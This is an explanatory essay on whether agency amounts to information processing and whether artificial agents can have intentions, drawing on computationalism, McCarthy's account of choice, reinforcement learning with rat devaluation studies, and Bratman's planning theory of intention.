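# Agency as information processing, and whether artificial agents have intentions

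## What does it mean to say that agency is information processing?

Agency is the capacity to act. Someone who crosses a room to shut a window is acting, but someone knocked over by a gust of wind is not, even though both bodies move. Philosophers have long argued about what makes the difference. One answer, which the computer made far more popular, is that it depends on how the movement came about. The person at the window took in information, worked out what each of her options would lead to, and moved as a result. If working this out is computation, then perhaps acting is fundamentally computational, and a machine that carried out the right computation would be an agent too.

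The idea that agency is information processing is older than the computer. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that reasoning is "nothing but reckoning". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), he thought that sensing, imagining and deliberating about action also follow mechanical principles, which things built quite differently could follow. Alan Turing gave a mathematical account of reckoning in 1936. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943 that networks of neurons compute, and Hilary Putnam brought the proposal into philosophy in the 1960s. *Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo, 2026) describes it as now the main paradigm in cognitive science, but warns that "information processing" is too generic a phrase to commit anyone to much. One has to add what information is and which processes count, so it is better to begin with computation.

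### A machine with two states

In *What is functionalism?*, the philosopher Ned Block (1996) illustrates the idea with a very small machine that tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. The machine has two internal states, S1 and S2, and starts in S1.

| Input | If the machine is in S1 | If the machine is in S2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | emits "Odd", goes to S2 | emits "Even", goes to S1 |

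A machine that starts in state S1 receives three 1s. On the first, it outputs "Odd" and moves to state S2. On the second, it outputs "Even" and returns to S1, and on the third it outputs "Odd" again. The current state and the input alone determine the output and the next state. This is *computation*, a rule-governed change of states in which what happens next depends on the form of the states, whatever they are made of.

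Block holds that S1 consists entirely in relations. To be in S1 is to be in the first of two states such that a 1 received in the first leads to "Odd" and a move to the second, and a 1 received in the second leads to "Even" and a move back. S1 can't be the position of a gear, because one could build the machine out of gears or transistors and either version would have an S1. The gears or transistors *realise* the state. Artificial minds look possible because different materials can realise the same state, which philosophers call multiple realisation.

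Turing's machines have the same sort of table, but they also have a memory, an unlimited tape on which they read, write and erase symbols one cell at a time. Turing argued that such machines can carry out any step-by-step symbolic procedure that a human could, and later theorists have almost universally agreed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*. He also proved that some of these machines are universal, meaning that they can reproduce what any other Turing machine does when given a coded copy of its table. This is roughly why one laptop can run so many programs.

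Careless labeling can make almost anything seem to compute. Block denies that a bucket of water is a parity machine, even though its states can be labeled to look like one. Suppose someone shouts "one" at the bucket twice, with a pause between. The water is in a different physical configuration at each shout, so the two configurations could be labeled S1 and S2, and the heat the bucket gives off could be called "Odd" the first time and "Even" the second. But the table that defines a parity machine also covers what would have happened with different inputs. Without the second shout, a real parity machine would have stayed in S2, while the water would have kept changing.

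The *computational theory of mind* is the view that mental states and processes are computational states and processes. Its defenders mean this literally, though people often hear it as a metaphor in which the brain is hardware and the mind is software. The theory can allow for differences between a mind and the machines Turing described. A mind takes in light and sound and moves muscles, its memory is finite, it probably does many things in parallel, and its next state may be only probable given the present one. The theory also doesn't require that anyone could program a mind the way one programs a laptop. Some computationalists work with neural networks instead of a tape of symbols. In these networks, activation spreads through weighted connections between simple units.

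*Functionalism* is the related view that a mental state is defined by what it does (its causes, effects and relations to other states) rather than by what it is made of. On a crude version, pain is whatever state tends to be caused by bodily injury and to cause wincing and a wish to be rid of it. People often confuse functionalism with computationalism, which is a claim about mental processes rather than about what makes a state the state it is. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the view that thinking is computation over an inner "language of thought", pointed out that one can accept computationalism without accepting functionalism.

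Putnam's early theory combined them. On that theory, to believe that it will rain is to be in a state like S1, but in an enormously larger table. The belief leads someone to take an umbrella only in combination with another state, such as wanting to stay dry. A man who enjoys singing in the rain can hold the same belief and leave his umbrella at home. Functionalists take seriously how large and intricate the table must be. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, describes a Coke machine whose two states one could crudely read as desires for a dollar and for fifty cents, but he adds that no functionalist would claim it desires anything.

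### Being about something and meaning to do something

The technical terms *intentionality* and *intention* look similar but mean different things. *Intentionality* is the philosophers' word for aboutness. The belief that Emmanuel Macron is French is about Macron, and it is true if he is French. A desire to eat chocolate is about eating chocolate, and eating some fulfils it. *Intention* is closer to the everyday word. An intention is a state of being settled on doing something or bringing something about, and it guides action and further planning. Every intention has intentionality, since it is about what the agent means to do, but some states with intentionality are not intentions, such as a belief about tomorrow's weather.

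The adjective "intentional" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. An "intentional state" is usually a state that is about something, whereas an "intentional action" is one that somebody does on purpose. So showing that a program has internal states about Paris would not show that it intends to do anything.

The parity machine's output "Odd" is about numbers because people read it that way. This is *derived intentionality*, which words on a page also have. A state that is about something by itself has *original intentionality*. Müller, in *Philosophy of AI*, gives the example of the switch settings 1010110, which may stand for the letter V, the number 86, a shade of grey or a shade of green, depending on the conventions in force. John Searle's Chinese room argument, which has its own section below, is meant to show that running a program never produces more than derived intentionality.

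### Two senses of "agent"

According to the conception of action that Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson established, every action is intentional under some description. Suppose you turn on the light and so alert a burglar you didn't know was there. You meant to turn on the light, but you didn't mean to alert anybody. Alerting the burglar is still something you did, because it is the same event as turning on the light, which you did intentionally.

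The *standard theory of action*, which grew out of Davidson's work, adds that behaviour is action when beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. These states have to make sense of the behaviour from the agent's own point of view, as when you flip a switch because you want to see and believe that the switch will help. The phrase "in the right way" excludes flukes, such as a man whose wish to drop a glass makes him so nervous that it slips. Davidson at first took an intention to be just a desire plus a belief, but most philosophers of action now think that it is a separate state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the theory implies that a being can act intentionally if and only if it has the right functional organisation, one in which such states would cause the right movements in the right way.

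That last formula will appeal to functionalists, and it connects the theory of action to the theory of computation. If organisation is what makes something an agent, and if running a program can give a machine that organisation, then running a program can make a machine an agent. Most of the objections in later sections are to one of those two premises.

Textbooks of artificial intelligence require much less of an agent. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's chapter *Intelligent Agents*, a thing counts as an agent if we can view it as using sensors to perceive its surroundings and actuators, such as motors, to affect them. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. Its percepts are which square it is on and whether there is dirt there. If there is dirt, it sucks; otherwise it moves to the other square. The *agent function* pairs every possible history of percepts with an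 action, and the *agent program* runs inside the machine and produces those actions. Russell and Norvig offer this definition as a tool for analysis, not as a claim about which things in the world are agents. They remark that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 when given 2 + 2, but that doing so would hardly help anyone understand the calculator.

The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*, by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, counts worms, thermostats, companies and countries as agents. In the 2023 edition, the section *Agents Situated in Environments* attributes preferences to a thermostat, such as keeping the room pleasant. It grants that the thermostat arguably doesn't know of these preferences, and that an agent's preferences are often its designer's. Another section, *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, says that only how an agent acts matters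 in judging it. A defender of the standard theory can't accept that as an account of intentional action, because on that theory it matters whether a machine weighs reasons or looks up each response in a gigantic list, even if the agent function is the same in both cases.

Both senses of "agent" are useful in the right context, but an argument goes wrong when it switches from one to the other, as in "this program is an agent, agents have intentions, therefore this program has intentions." Calling something an *artificial agent* implies only that it is an artificial system that takes in information and selects outputs that affect its surroundings.

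Many organisms fall between the thermostat and the person at the light switch. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires, which excludes every nonhuman animal. Others attribute such states to animals wherever that best explains their behavior. Daniel Dennett, whose view has its own section, ties the attribution to successful prediction. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, sees a general problem in starting from human intentional action, because this makes it hard to give any positive account of simpler agency. One solution is to read the standard theory as a theory of intentional agency only, which leaves room for organisms that act without representing anything. That reading seems sensible, and it means that "is it an agent?" may have more than one correct answer for the same system.

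### Three claims of different strength

People who call agency information processing may be making any of three claims.

The weakest claim, the *modelling claim*, is that computation can model agency. Psychologists already model people as updating probabilities on new evidence and choosing acts by their probable value, and these models fit a fair amount of human behaviour. Refuting the claim would require some feature of acting that no program could reproduce even approximately. Showing that today's programs fail at something would not be enough, since another program might succeed. Critics have proposed creativity, arguing that a computer can do only what its algorithms instruct, but Müller doubts that there is a clear notion of creativity on which the argument works. But very little follows if the modelling claim is true. Meteorologists model storms on computers, and this does not show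 that storms compute or that there are storms inside the computers.

The *implementation claim* is that brains produce agency by computing. Evidence about the brain could overturn this claim, but which evidence would do so depends on what it takes for a physical thing to compute. Colombo describes two rival accounts. On the mechanistic account, a brain computes if one of its biological functions is to manipulate such things as the rate or timing of nerve impulses by a step-by-step procedure. Evidence that choices depend on metabolic or bodily details that no such procedure captures would then count against the claim. On the semantic account, only systems that manipulate representations compute, so a brain without representations would not compute. If the standard for computing is so loose that even a bucket of water meets it, the claim becomes irrefutable but worthless. The positive evidence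 is thinner than the popularity of the view suggests. Computational models have been fruitful in psychology and neuroscience, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, there is still no well-confirmed theory of exactly how neurons carry out Turing-style computation.

The strongest claim is the *identity claim*, that agency is just a certain kind of computation, so any system running that computation is an agent. Searle used the label "strong AI" for the corresponding claim about minds, that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. The identity claim would be false if even one system ran the computation without being an agent, or if even one agent did not run it.

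Block describes a possible case of the right information processing without agency. Two people could act out the parity machine, each in charge of one box of the table. In principle, a vast army of people could act out the table of an entire human mind in the same way, connected to a robot body that would then react just as a person does. Block asks whether the army would have a mind, but focuses mainly on pain and the experience of red. This leaves a defender of the identity claim some room, because the whole arrangement might want things, plan and act even if the army feels nothing. William Lycan suggested writing much of human physiology into the functional description, so that the army no longer satisfies it. That may work, but then an ordinary computer running a planning program would presumably not qualify as an agent either.

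The point about rain does not refute the identity claim, because simulating some processes also carries them out. A simulated storm leaves everything dry, but a simulated addition yields the actual sum, and a computer wired to a lamp can turn on the light. Neither side can assume an answer to whether acting is more like raining or more like adding. A defender of the identity claim must also say which computation they mean. The usual candidates are procedures that simulate the outcomes of different options and compare them, which the next section examines.

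The claim that agency is information processing has two parts, that information processing is necessary for agency and that it is sufficient, and one can accept either without the other. In 1976, the artificial intelligence pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made both claims about general intelligence and "physical symbol systems", their term for machines that build and transform structures of symbols. In the passage that Serendip Studio's *Physical Symbol System Hypothesis* reproduces, "necessary" means that any generally intelligent system will prove on analysis to be such a machine, and "sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough machine of this kind to exhibit general intelligence.

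The same distinction applies to agency. All agency could be computation even if no computation suffices for agency, for instance because an agent must also be alive. A data centre could then run the right program without acting in the full sense. Alternatively, some computation might suffice for agency even though some animals are agents without it. *Foundations of Computational Agents* leaves open whether all intelligent agents are computational, and the engineering it teaches does not depend on the answer.

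For artificial agents, the relevant claim is that information processing is sufficient for agency. Evidence about brains bears on this claim only indirectly, because a computer might be an agent even if brains do not compute, and if brains do compute, the computation might produce agency only in living tissue. The claim is nearly trivial in the textbook sense of "agent", which covers even a vacuum cleaner that moves between two squares, so the dispute is about agents that intend what they do.

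### Acting, intending and being responsible

Suppose a trading program sells a large block of shares and the price collapses. In the textbook sense, the program plainly acted, since it took in prices and put out orders. Whether it *intended* the collapse, or even the sale, depends on whether anything in it was committed to bringing that about, which we can't determine from a log of its orders. Whether it is *responsible* is a separate question, because responsibility requires a *moral agent*, a being whom others can properly hold responsible for what it does.

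Action, intention and blame don't always occur together in familiar cases either. A cat stalking a bird acts, and very plausibly intends to catch it, but nobody thinks the cat is to blame. A driver who forgets to switch on his headlights may be to blame for an accident he never intended. The firm that ran the trading program may be responsible for the losses even if the program intended nothing.

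## How can weighing options and simulating their outcomes be computation?

A deterministic program can reason about several possible futures even though its state and input allow only one next step. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought this explained how such a program could deliberate. A person wondering whether to walk or take the bus seems to have two possible next steps, and if deliberating requires several possible futures, it is hard to see how a deterministic computation could do it. In McCarthy's view, the alternatives belong to the theory the program reasons with, so the program itself needs only one future.

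### A fixed rule and a branching theory

McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides a choice into two stages. The chooser works out what each available action would lead to, and then does the one whose result it prefers. He wrote this down in the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. In that language Result(a, s) stands for the situation that would follow if someone did action a in situation s. Nothing in the theory of Result settles which action anyone will do, so the theory branches. Two further formulas settle it, for an actor with two options:

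1. Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)
2. Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = a1 if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)); otherwise a2

The actor does whatever Choose picks out (formula 1). Choose picks out a1 if the actor prefers a1's result to a2's, and a2 otherwise (formula 2).

In McCarthy's example, greedy John is in situation S0. Action A1 would put him in S1, where he has $2.0 million, and A2 would put him in S2, where he has $1.0 million. John prefers any situation in which he is richer, so he prefers S1 to S2. Formula 2 therefore picks out A1, and formula 1 yields Occurs(Does(John, A1), S0), meaning that John does A1 in S0. His choice isn't random, and anyone who knew the facts could have predicted it. Yet the derivation used S2, a situation that will never exist, and if A2 had led to $3.0 million, the same formulas would have made John do A2.

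McCarthy took S1 and S2 to be rough sketches that the chooser makes in order to decide, rather than complete states of the world. He thought that finding the right kind of sketch was part of the problem of building human-level AI.

Results are usually uncertain, too. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, describe someone deciding whether to walk or take the bus to campus when the chance of rain is 0.8. Getting wet is worth −10 to her and the exercise is worth +5, so a wet walk scores −5 and a dry one +5. The expected score of walking is (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3, and she should take the bus if it scores higher. Adlam and colleagues grant that people seldom do such calculations and often choose badly, but they think the calculations still capture the approximate form of many decisions.

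Adlam and colleagues also point out that deliberation requires copying. To compare the walk with the bus ride, she needs her picture of the situation twice, once to add the walk and once to add the ride. Ordinary computers copy data easily. But quantum mechanics rules out any procedure that perfectly copies an arbitrary unknown quantum state, so a system that stayed purely quantum could not deliberate like this. They prove that it could not reliably select and perform the best action even with an unlimited supply of ready-made copies. If they are right, an agent of this kind can be made of many materials, but it cannot be purely quantum.

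### What a planner means by "could"

McCarthy's formulas leave out the strong feeling people have, when they choose, that they could do either thing. Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) explains this feeling using simple planners, which were among the earliest AI programs. Such a program has a starting state, a goal, and a list of actions that turn one state into another. To find a plan, it can keep a growing collection of states it has found a way to reach. If it starts in San Jose, and its actions include driving from San Jose to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it can add Berkeley to the collection. The program has a plan once the collection includes the goal.

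The planner labels its own actions "reachable" from the start, because otherwise it would have nothing to search. It then gives the same label to whatever would follow from something already labeled reachable. For example, you can throw a rock, and a thrown rock would break the window, so you can break the window. Yudkowsky proposes that human brains run some planning procedure of this general sort, and that "I could" is what the label feels like from the inside. On this view, "I could" means "I could reach this state by taking that action, if I wanted to".

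This makes "could" compatible with determinism. A man at the edge of a cliff who has no wish to die could jump, because if he chose to jump, he would go over. It may also be physically impossible that he will jump, because his brain is arranged so that he won't choose to. He can't use that impossibility to skip deliberating, because he finds out what he will choose only by finishing the deliberation.

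This explanation of why deliberators think in terms of what they could do seems right to methodical builders of planners, and it is fairly hard to improve on. It needs a small repair as an account of when "she could" is true, because labels can be wrong. A woman whose door has locked behind her without her noticing will label the corridor as reachable, even though she can't get there. Whether she could leave must therefore depend on whether the plan would work if she tried it. Some philosophers require more, holding that freedom needs alternatives that are open even given the entire past, but that dispute belongs with moral responsibility.

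### Calculating a value and remembering one

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, has made the idea of choosing by consequences more exact by distinguishing the reward of a state from its value. Haas illustrates this with coffee in *Reinforcement learning*. Drinking it is rewarding and grinding the beans is not, but grinding has value because it leads to the coffee.

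*Model-based control* means choosing an action by computing its likely outcomes from a world model and comparing their values. A *world model* is an internal representation of how states of the world follow from one another and from actions. The value of doing action a in state s is

Q(s,a) = sum over s′ of P(s′|s,a) [R + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is a state that might come next, and P(s′|s,a) is its probability if the chooser does a in s. R is the immediate reward, and V(s′) is the value of s′, given what the chooser can do from there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If grinding the beans brings no immediate reward, certainly leads to a state with a value of 10, and γ is 0.9, then grinding is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

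Suppose an animal has two levers. One gives food, worth 10, with probability 0.8, and the other gives water, worth 6, with probability 0.9. No further reward follows either press, so V(s′) is zero. The food lever is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the water lever 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the animal presses for food. Then it eats until it is nearly full, and food is worth only 1. A model-based chooser puts the new number into the formula, gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the food lever, and switches to water on its next press.

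*Model-free control* means choosing by a stored value learned from past reward, without representing the outcome. A model-free chooser remembers only that the food lever is worth 8 and the water lever 5.4. The 8 contains no trace of food, so learning that food has lost its appeal doesn't change it. It changes only when the chooser presses the lever and gets a disappointing reward. In Q-learning, a standard model-free method that Butlin (2022) explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the stored value moves some way in the direction of the error

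R + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

where Q(s′,a′) is the stored value of the best action in the next state. Suppose each press moves the value a tenth of the way. Then it takes five presses, on average, for the food lever to fall from 8 to below 5.4, and only then does the animal switch.

Choosing this way takes little computation, even though it looks stupid. A chooser with 30 options at every step would have to consider 810,000 sequences to look four steps ahead, but with stored values it only has to compare the values of its current options. Q-learning also copes with delayed rewards, because each update passes some of the credit for a reward back to the preceding action. A model-free system can therefore learn to grind coffee beans without representing the coffee they will make.

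McCarthy considered a variant of his theory that would cover this, in which the actor has preferences between actions themselves rather than between their results. He was doubtful because he couldn't see how to represent such preferences except through results. Stored values are one way to represent them, although these values have to be learned first.

### Do animals and people choose this way?

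Psychologists run experiments much like the lever example, called outcome devaluation. In the experiment in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats learned to press two levers for two different rewards. The researchers then gave them their fill of one reward and returned them to the levers, which delivered nothing for the first five minutes. This was essential because a model-free rat could otherwise have discovered the food's new value by eating it. The rats pressed that reward's lever less than the other, a difference that chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand such experiments. Earlier exposure to cocaine made no detectable difference.

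Other rats behave like the model-free chooser. In *Stimulus control of habits*, researchers used lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, to turn one group against sucrose pellets. A comparison group got harmless salt solution. Both groups pressed about equally while the levers delivered nothing. The first group already had the aversion, but it reduced their pressing only once pellets came again.

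A common explanation is that practice turns deliberate acts into habits. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training did press less after 45 minutes with the flavour of liquid food they had been working for than after the same time with another flavour. But long training does not reliably produce habit. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats still pressed less for alcohol after a free helping of it, even after at least 100 training sessions, though individual rats changed in different directions. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues doubt that habits are model-free control at all. Their doubt is understandable, because a model-free chooser still picks whatever has brought the most reward, while a habit in the older sense is a response that a stimulus sets off, regardless of what the response is worth.

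For people, the best-known test is a two-stage game that Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. The player first picks one of two symbols. Symbol A leads to a pink pair of options 70 per cent of the time and a blue pair 30 per cent of the time, and for symbol B the chances are reversed. The player then picks from the pair and may win money, with odds that drift during the game. Suppose someone picks A, gets the blue pair, and wins. A model-free chooser attributes the win to A and picks it again. A model-based chooser picks B, because B is more likely to lead to the blue pair. The 17 participants, playing about 200 rounds each, showed signs of both strategies. It is uncertain how much of the model-free part is real, since Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found in 2020 that people who received clearer instructions played in an almost purely model-based way.

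Evidence also comes from recordings of the hippocampus, which contains "place cells". Each is active when the animal is in a particular location, so researchers can infer a position from the pattern of activity. *Neurocognitive free will* (Hills, 2019) reviews recordings in which awake animals replay such patterns before making a decision. In a 2007 study of rats by Adam Johnson and David Redish, the position inferred from the recordings moved ahead of the animal at a fork in the maze, first down one arm and then down the other. This is about as close as anyone has come to observing an animal simulate its options. This activity alone doesn't show that the rat compares the arms and uses the comparison to choose one.

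The brain evidence for model-free learning is at least as good. In the 1990s researchers found that the firing of dopamine neurons closely follows the kind of error a model-free learner uses to correct its values. Daw remarks in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search* on how surprising it is that one of the most successful theories of how brains choose involves no search, since people usually imagine planning as a search through possible routes.

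McCarthy believed that almost no animal compares consequences, and he doubted that even apes do. The rats with two levers make that view hard to defend, at least for comparisons as simple as greedy John's. But the rats may not have simulated much, since a rat can pass the test by recalling that a lever delivers food and finding that it doesn't want food.

McCarthy proposed a more demanding experiment. An ape moves a lever left or right, which pushes a prize off a shelf on that side. The prize bounces off six baffles and ends up with either the ape or a rival. The ape can see the whole apparatus. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 2⁶ = 64 arrangements. The ape trains on 32 of them and then faces the other 32. If it gets those right without further trial and error, McCarthy argued, it is reasonable to conclude that it follows the prize in its mind from baffle to baffle. Memory for particular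 arrangements couldn't explain its success, and the probability of guessing right 32 times in a row is about one in four billion. But the ape could still succeed by using a shortcut. If the last baffle alone decided where the prize fell, the ape would only need to look at that one, so the experimenter would have to make every baffle matter.

### Does looking ahead amount to acting for reasons?

On the standard theory of action, someone's reasons for acting are roughly what she wants and what she believes will get it. A model-based chooser has something resembling both. R-Max, an algorithm that Butlin describes, keeps one table of which states follow from which actions and another of how rewarding each state is. It fills in both from experience, then picks its next action by calculating the total reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. The first table functions like beliefs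 and the second like desires. A model-free chooser stores only a single number for each option, which combines the two kinds of information so that neither can be recovered.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, concludes that systems which search forward through a model can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. They represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals, and they act on those representations. For example, if an animal wants food, the fact that the food lever gives food counts in favour of pressing it, and in a model-based chooser this fact helps cause the press.

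In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung objects that this describes only goal-directed control. Your brain also computes the likely outcomes of different ways of moving your arm, using motor representations that you can neither experience nor think about. Nobody would say that those computations are your reasons for reaching as you do. So Dung requires that the reasons be the system's own. The system should have beliefs, meaning informational states that it can combine with different motives and revise in light of evidence, and it should be able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. Dung considers this enough for intentional agency, but leaves open whether a system could own its reasons in less sophisticated ways.

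The arm example shows that forward search somewhere inside a system isn't enough to give the whole system reasons. It is less clear that the example counts against R-Max. We deny that the motor computations are your reasons partly because they are separate from you, an agent with other beliefs and desires. In R-Max, the search is not a small part of a larger system. One can conclude from this that the reasons belong to R-Max, or that there is no agent for them to belong to, and the algorithm is consistent with both conclusions. Requiring reflection would settle the matter, but it would probably also mean that the rats with two levers have no reasons.

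In *Agency as a functional kind* (*Mind & Language*, 2026), Davoody Beni goes further than Butlin and treats this sort of modelling as the essence of agency. An essential property, in this sense, explains the other properties that members of a kind share, somewhat as atomic structure explains the common properties of gold. Davoody Beni proposes that the essential property of agents is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of their actions. This definition covers both natural and artificial agents.

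Much depends on how strictly one reads "counterfactual". *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) grades agents partly by the kind of question their models can answer. The lowest level covers which things tend to occur together, the second covers what will happen if the agent does something, and the third covers what would have happened if it had acted differently. Greedy John needs only the second, and far fewer animals would have agency if it required the third.

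It is sensible to require an *ability* to model outcomes, because a practised driver who brakes out of habit then still counts as an agent. But the ability isn't enough. A machine could accurately model the results of turning left and of turning right, and then always turn left regardless of those results. The models have to affect what the machine does, as they do in McCarthy's second formula.

### The program that looks up its moves

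McCarthy saw that two programs could make the same moves while only one considered any alternatives. The usual program for tic-tac-toe tries out possible moves and replies. But the game has so few positions that a program could instead look up the right move for each in a stored table and play identically. McCarthy denied that this second program would have even simple free will, since it doesn't compute the results of alternative moves or have preferences between them. So simple free will depends on a program's structure as well as its behaviour. Ken Thompson had built such lookup programs for chess, which play endgames with five or fewer pieces entirely from tables.

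The look-up program does not qualify under either Butlin's argument or Davoody Beni's definition, because it has no model of what its moves lead to. Somebody worked out its moves before the game began. R-Max also uses tables, so using a table isn't itself the problem, but R-Max's tables record what each action leads to, and it still has to work out what to do.

The look-up program also qualifies Yudkowsky's remark that no decision procedure can go directly to the one action it will output without first considering others, because the program does exactly that. Still, it seems that something must have considered the alternatives at some point. One could say that the deliberation happened when the programmer filled in the table, much as a doctor may follow a protocol that a committee thought through years before. Unlike the program, though, the doctor can usually say what the protocol is for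 and depart from it when it would do harm.

The two tic-tac-toe programs also behave alike only while the game stays the same. Suppose that three in a row now loses. If we reverse a single preference in the searching program, it immediately starts avoiding three in a row, while the look-up program goes on completing its rows. This is the same test as outcome devaluation in rats, and it shows that a difference in structure can lead to a difference in what a system *would* do. Doubling the table would cover the new game, but the goal could then change again. Adlam and colleagues make a related point about realistic environments, where a table would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays and goals. They conclude that a system which chooses well across so many circumstances must, in effect, contain a model of what its actions lead to. Their argument concerns feasibility and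 doesn't rule out a big enough table in principle. If one existed, McCarthy's verdict on it would have to rest on structure alone.

McCarthy also conjectured that successful chess programs must look ahead, because tables for the full game are infeasible. That turned out to be too strong, since in 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to play blitz chess at grandmaster level without searching through sequences of moves. There are evidently many possible methods between searching ahead and looking up moves in a full table. We would have to examine the inside of such a network to find out whether it had learned its own form of look-ahead.

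Butlin's 2022 paper draws the line in another place. It concerns the most basic sort of agency, and what matters there is how a system came to behave as it does. An agent's outputs must result from learning that is sensitive to how present outputs make later rewards possible. A program that plans with a model its programmer supplied is not an agent, because it hasn't learned. Neither is a network that engineers train to copy an agent's moves from examples, even if it copies them perfectly. But a model-free system that learned to play Atari games from the score is an agent, and remains one after its engineers have switched the learning off. The two tests come apart in both directions:

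| System | Computes and compares outcomes as it chooses (McCarthy) | Learned its behaviour through its effects on later reward (Butlin) |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe program with a supplied table of moves | No | No |
| Chess program that searches, using rules its programmer supplied | Yes | No |
| Trained model-free Atari player | No | Yes |
| R-Max, after learning its model | Yes | Yes |

McCarthy and Butlin disagree about the chess program. McCarthy asks what happens at the moment of choice, when the program does everything that greedy John does. Butlin asks whose purposes the choice serves, and thinks that a system gets goals of its own only through a suitable history. A system's history does not seem to affect whether it is deliberating, since a newly built copy of R-Max, with both tables already filled in, would go through exactly the same steps as the original. But history may help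 explain why winning should count as the program's goal at all.

### Is the chess program free?

McCarthy accepted that, by his definition, chess programs have free will. Many people will take this as a refutation, on the grounds that a definition by which a program that compares two sums of money has free will must have missed what we care about. McCarthy half expected this reaction and allowed such readers to call it "imitation free will if your philosophy forbids calling it real free will". He wanted to begin with the simplest case and add complications later, so he left out the knowledge that one has choices, the wish to have more of them, and praise and blame, all of which he thought would need further structure. He largely agreed with Daniel Dennett, but Dennett held that free will depends on a system's complexity, while McCarthy thought that greedy John might be about as simple as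 a free agent can get.

Choosing is different from choosing freely. The chess program considers several moves, works out where they lead, and plays one because of where it leads. If a person did that, we would call it choosing a move, and it is difficult to name a step that the program omits. One could object that the program doesn't understand what it is doing, or that nothing matters to it, but those objections would apply to any computation, however elaborate. Choosing freely ordinarily suggests something more. A human player can wonder whether winning is worth it, let a child win, or get up and go home. The program evaluates thousands of moves but never whether to try to win, because winning is built into the ranking it uses to evaluate them.

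## What does an intention add to a choice, and can a program have one?

A chess program that searches ten moves ahead chooses only the next one. It plays that move, waits for the reply, and searches again from the new position, so it is never committed to a later move. Many human choices are about later actions. A woman who decides on Monday to visit her sister on Saturday stops asking herself whether to go, and she turns down an invitation for Saturday evening because it would clash with the visit.

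"Intention" can also mean someone's aim in an act already under way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives examples of both uses. Its author intends to finish the article by the end of the month, and he is typing with the intention of writing an opening sentence. A program could have one kind of intention without the other. Computer scientists have built programs around intentions for the future and have mathematically defined the aim behind an act.

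### Deciding now what to do later

Davidson's early view, which reduced intention to a desire plus a belief, was about actions already under way. It doesn't cover a critic who intends to review a book she hasn't opened yet. Davidson later accepted that people have such intentions and proposed that an intention is an all-out judgement that an action is desirable.

The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that people can decide between options they judge equally good. Someone with two equally good routes home can pick one without thinking it better. Judging her route to be no worse than the other doesn't explain her intention either, because she thinks this about both routes but intends to take only one.

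Bratman (1987) treated intentions as parts of plans, which are usually incomplete, and asked what such plans do for the people who have them. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he gives the example of his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The decision settles when he will leave and means he must now decide how to get to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he is meeting an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out without comparing it with the other options. He then chooses between a cab and the bus by weighing speed and convenience against cost.

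Intentions differ from desires. A person can want to fly home on Sunday and also want to stay another week, but he can't sensibly intend both. Even someone's strongest desire may leave her undecided, since she can want a new job more than she wants to keep her old one and still be making up her mind. A desire combined with a belief about what she will do isn't enough for an intention either. She might predict that she will give in to her family and take the job, but not yet have decided to take it.

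These cases don't rule out a more complicated combination of beliefs and desires that does everything an intention does, and some philosophers still defend such a reduction. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani thinks this matters little for AI. If intentions have a distinct function in an agent's design, an engineer has reason to distinguish them from desires, whatever they are made of. That seems right, and it means a program could have intentions in Bratman's sense even if the reductive view is true.

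There are two reasons to plan actions in advance instead of choosing each one when the time comes. Deliberation takes time, and there may be little of it when one has to act. Plans also help people coordinate. For example, Bratman's wife can arrange to meet his plane only if he has more or less settled which plane he will be on.

Both reasons require plans to be fairly stable. Bratman thought Davidson missed this when he compared an intention to an "interim report", which one can revise as soon as one's view of the situation changes. Suppose Bratman has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected. If he thought it through again, he might prefer the concert. But thinking it through takes effort, and he may have fitted other plans around the theatre. So a person can reasonably carry out an intention that they would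 also have reasonably dropped if they had reconsidered it.

On Bratman's view, plans affect which options a person considers, and letting them do so is justified because planning helps people get what they want in the long run. He rejects the alternative explanation that deciding to do something gives you an extra reason to do it, because a foolish decision could then become sensible just because someone had made it.

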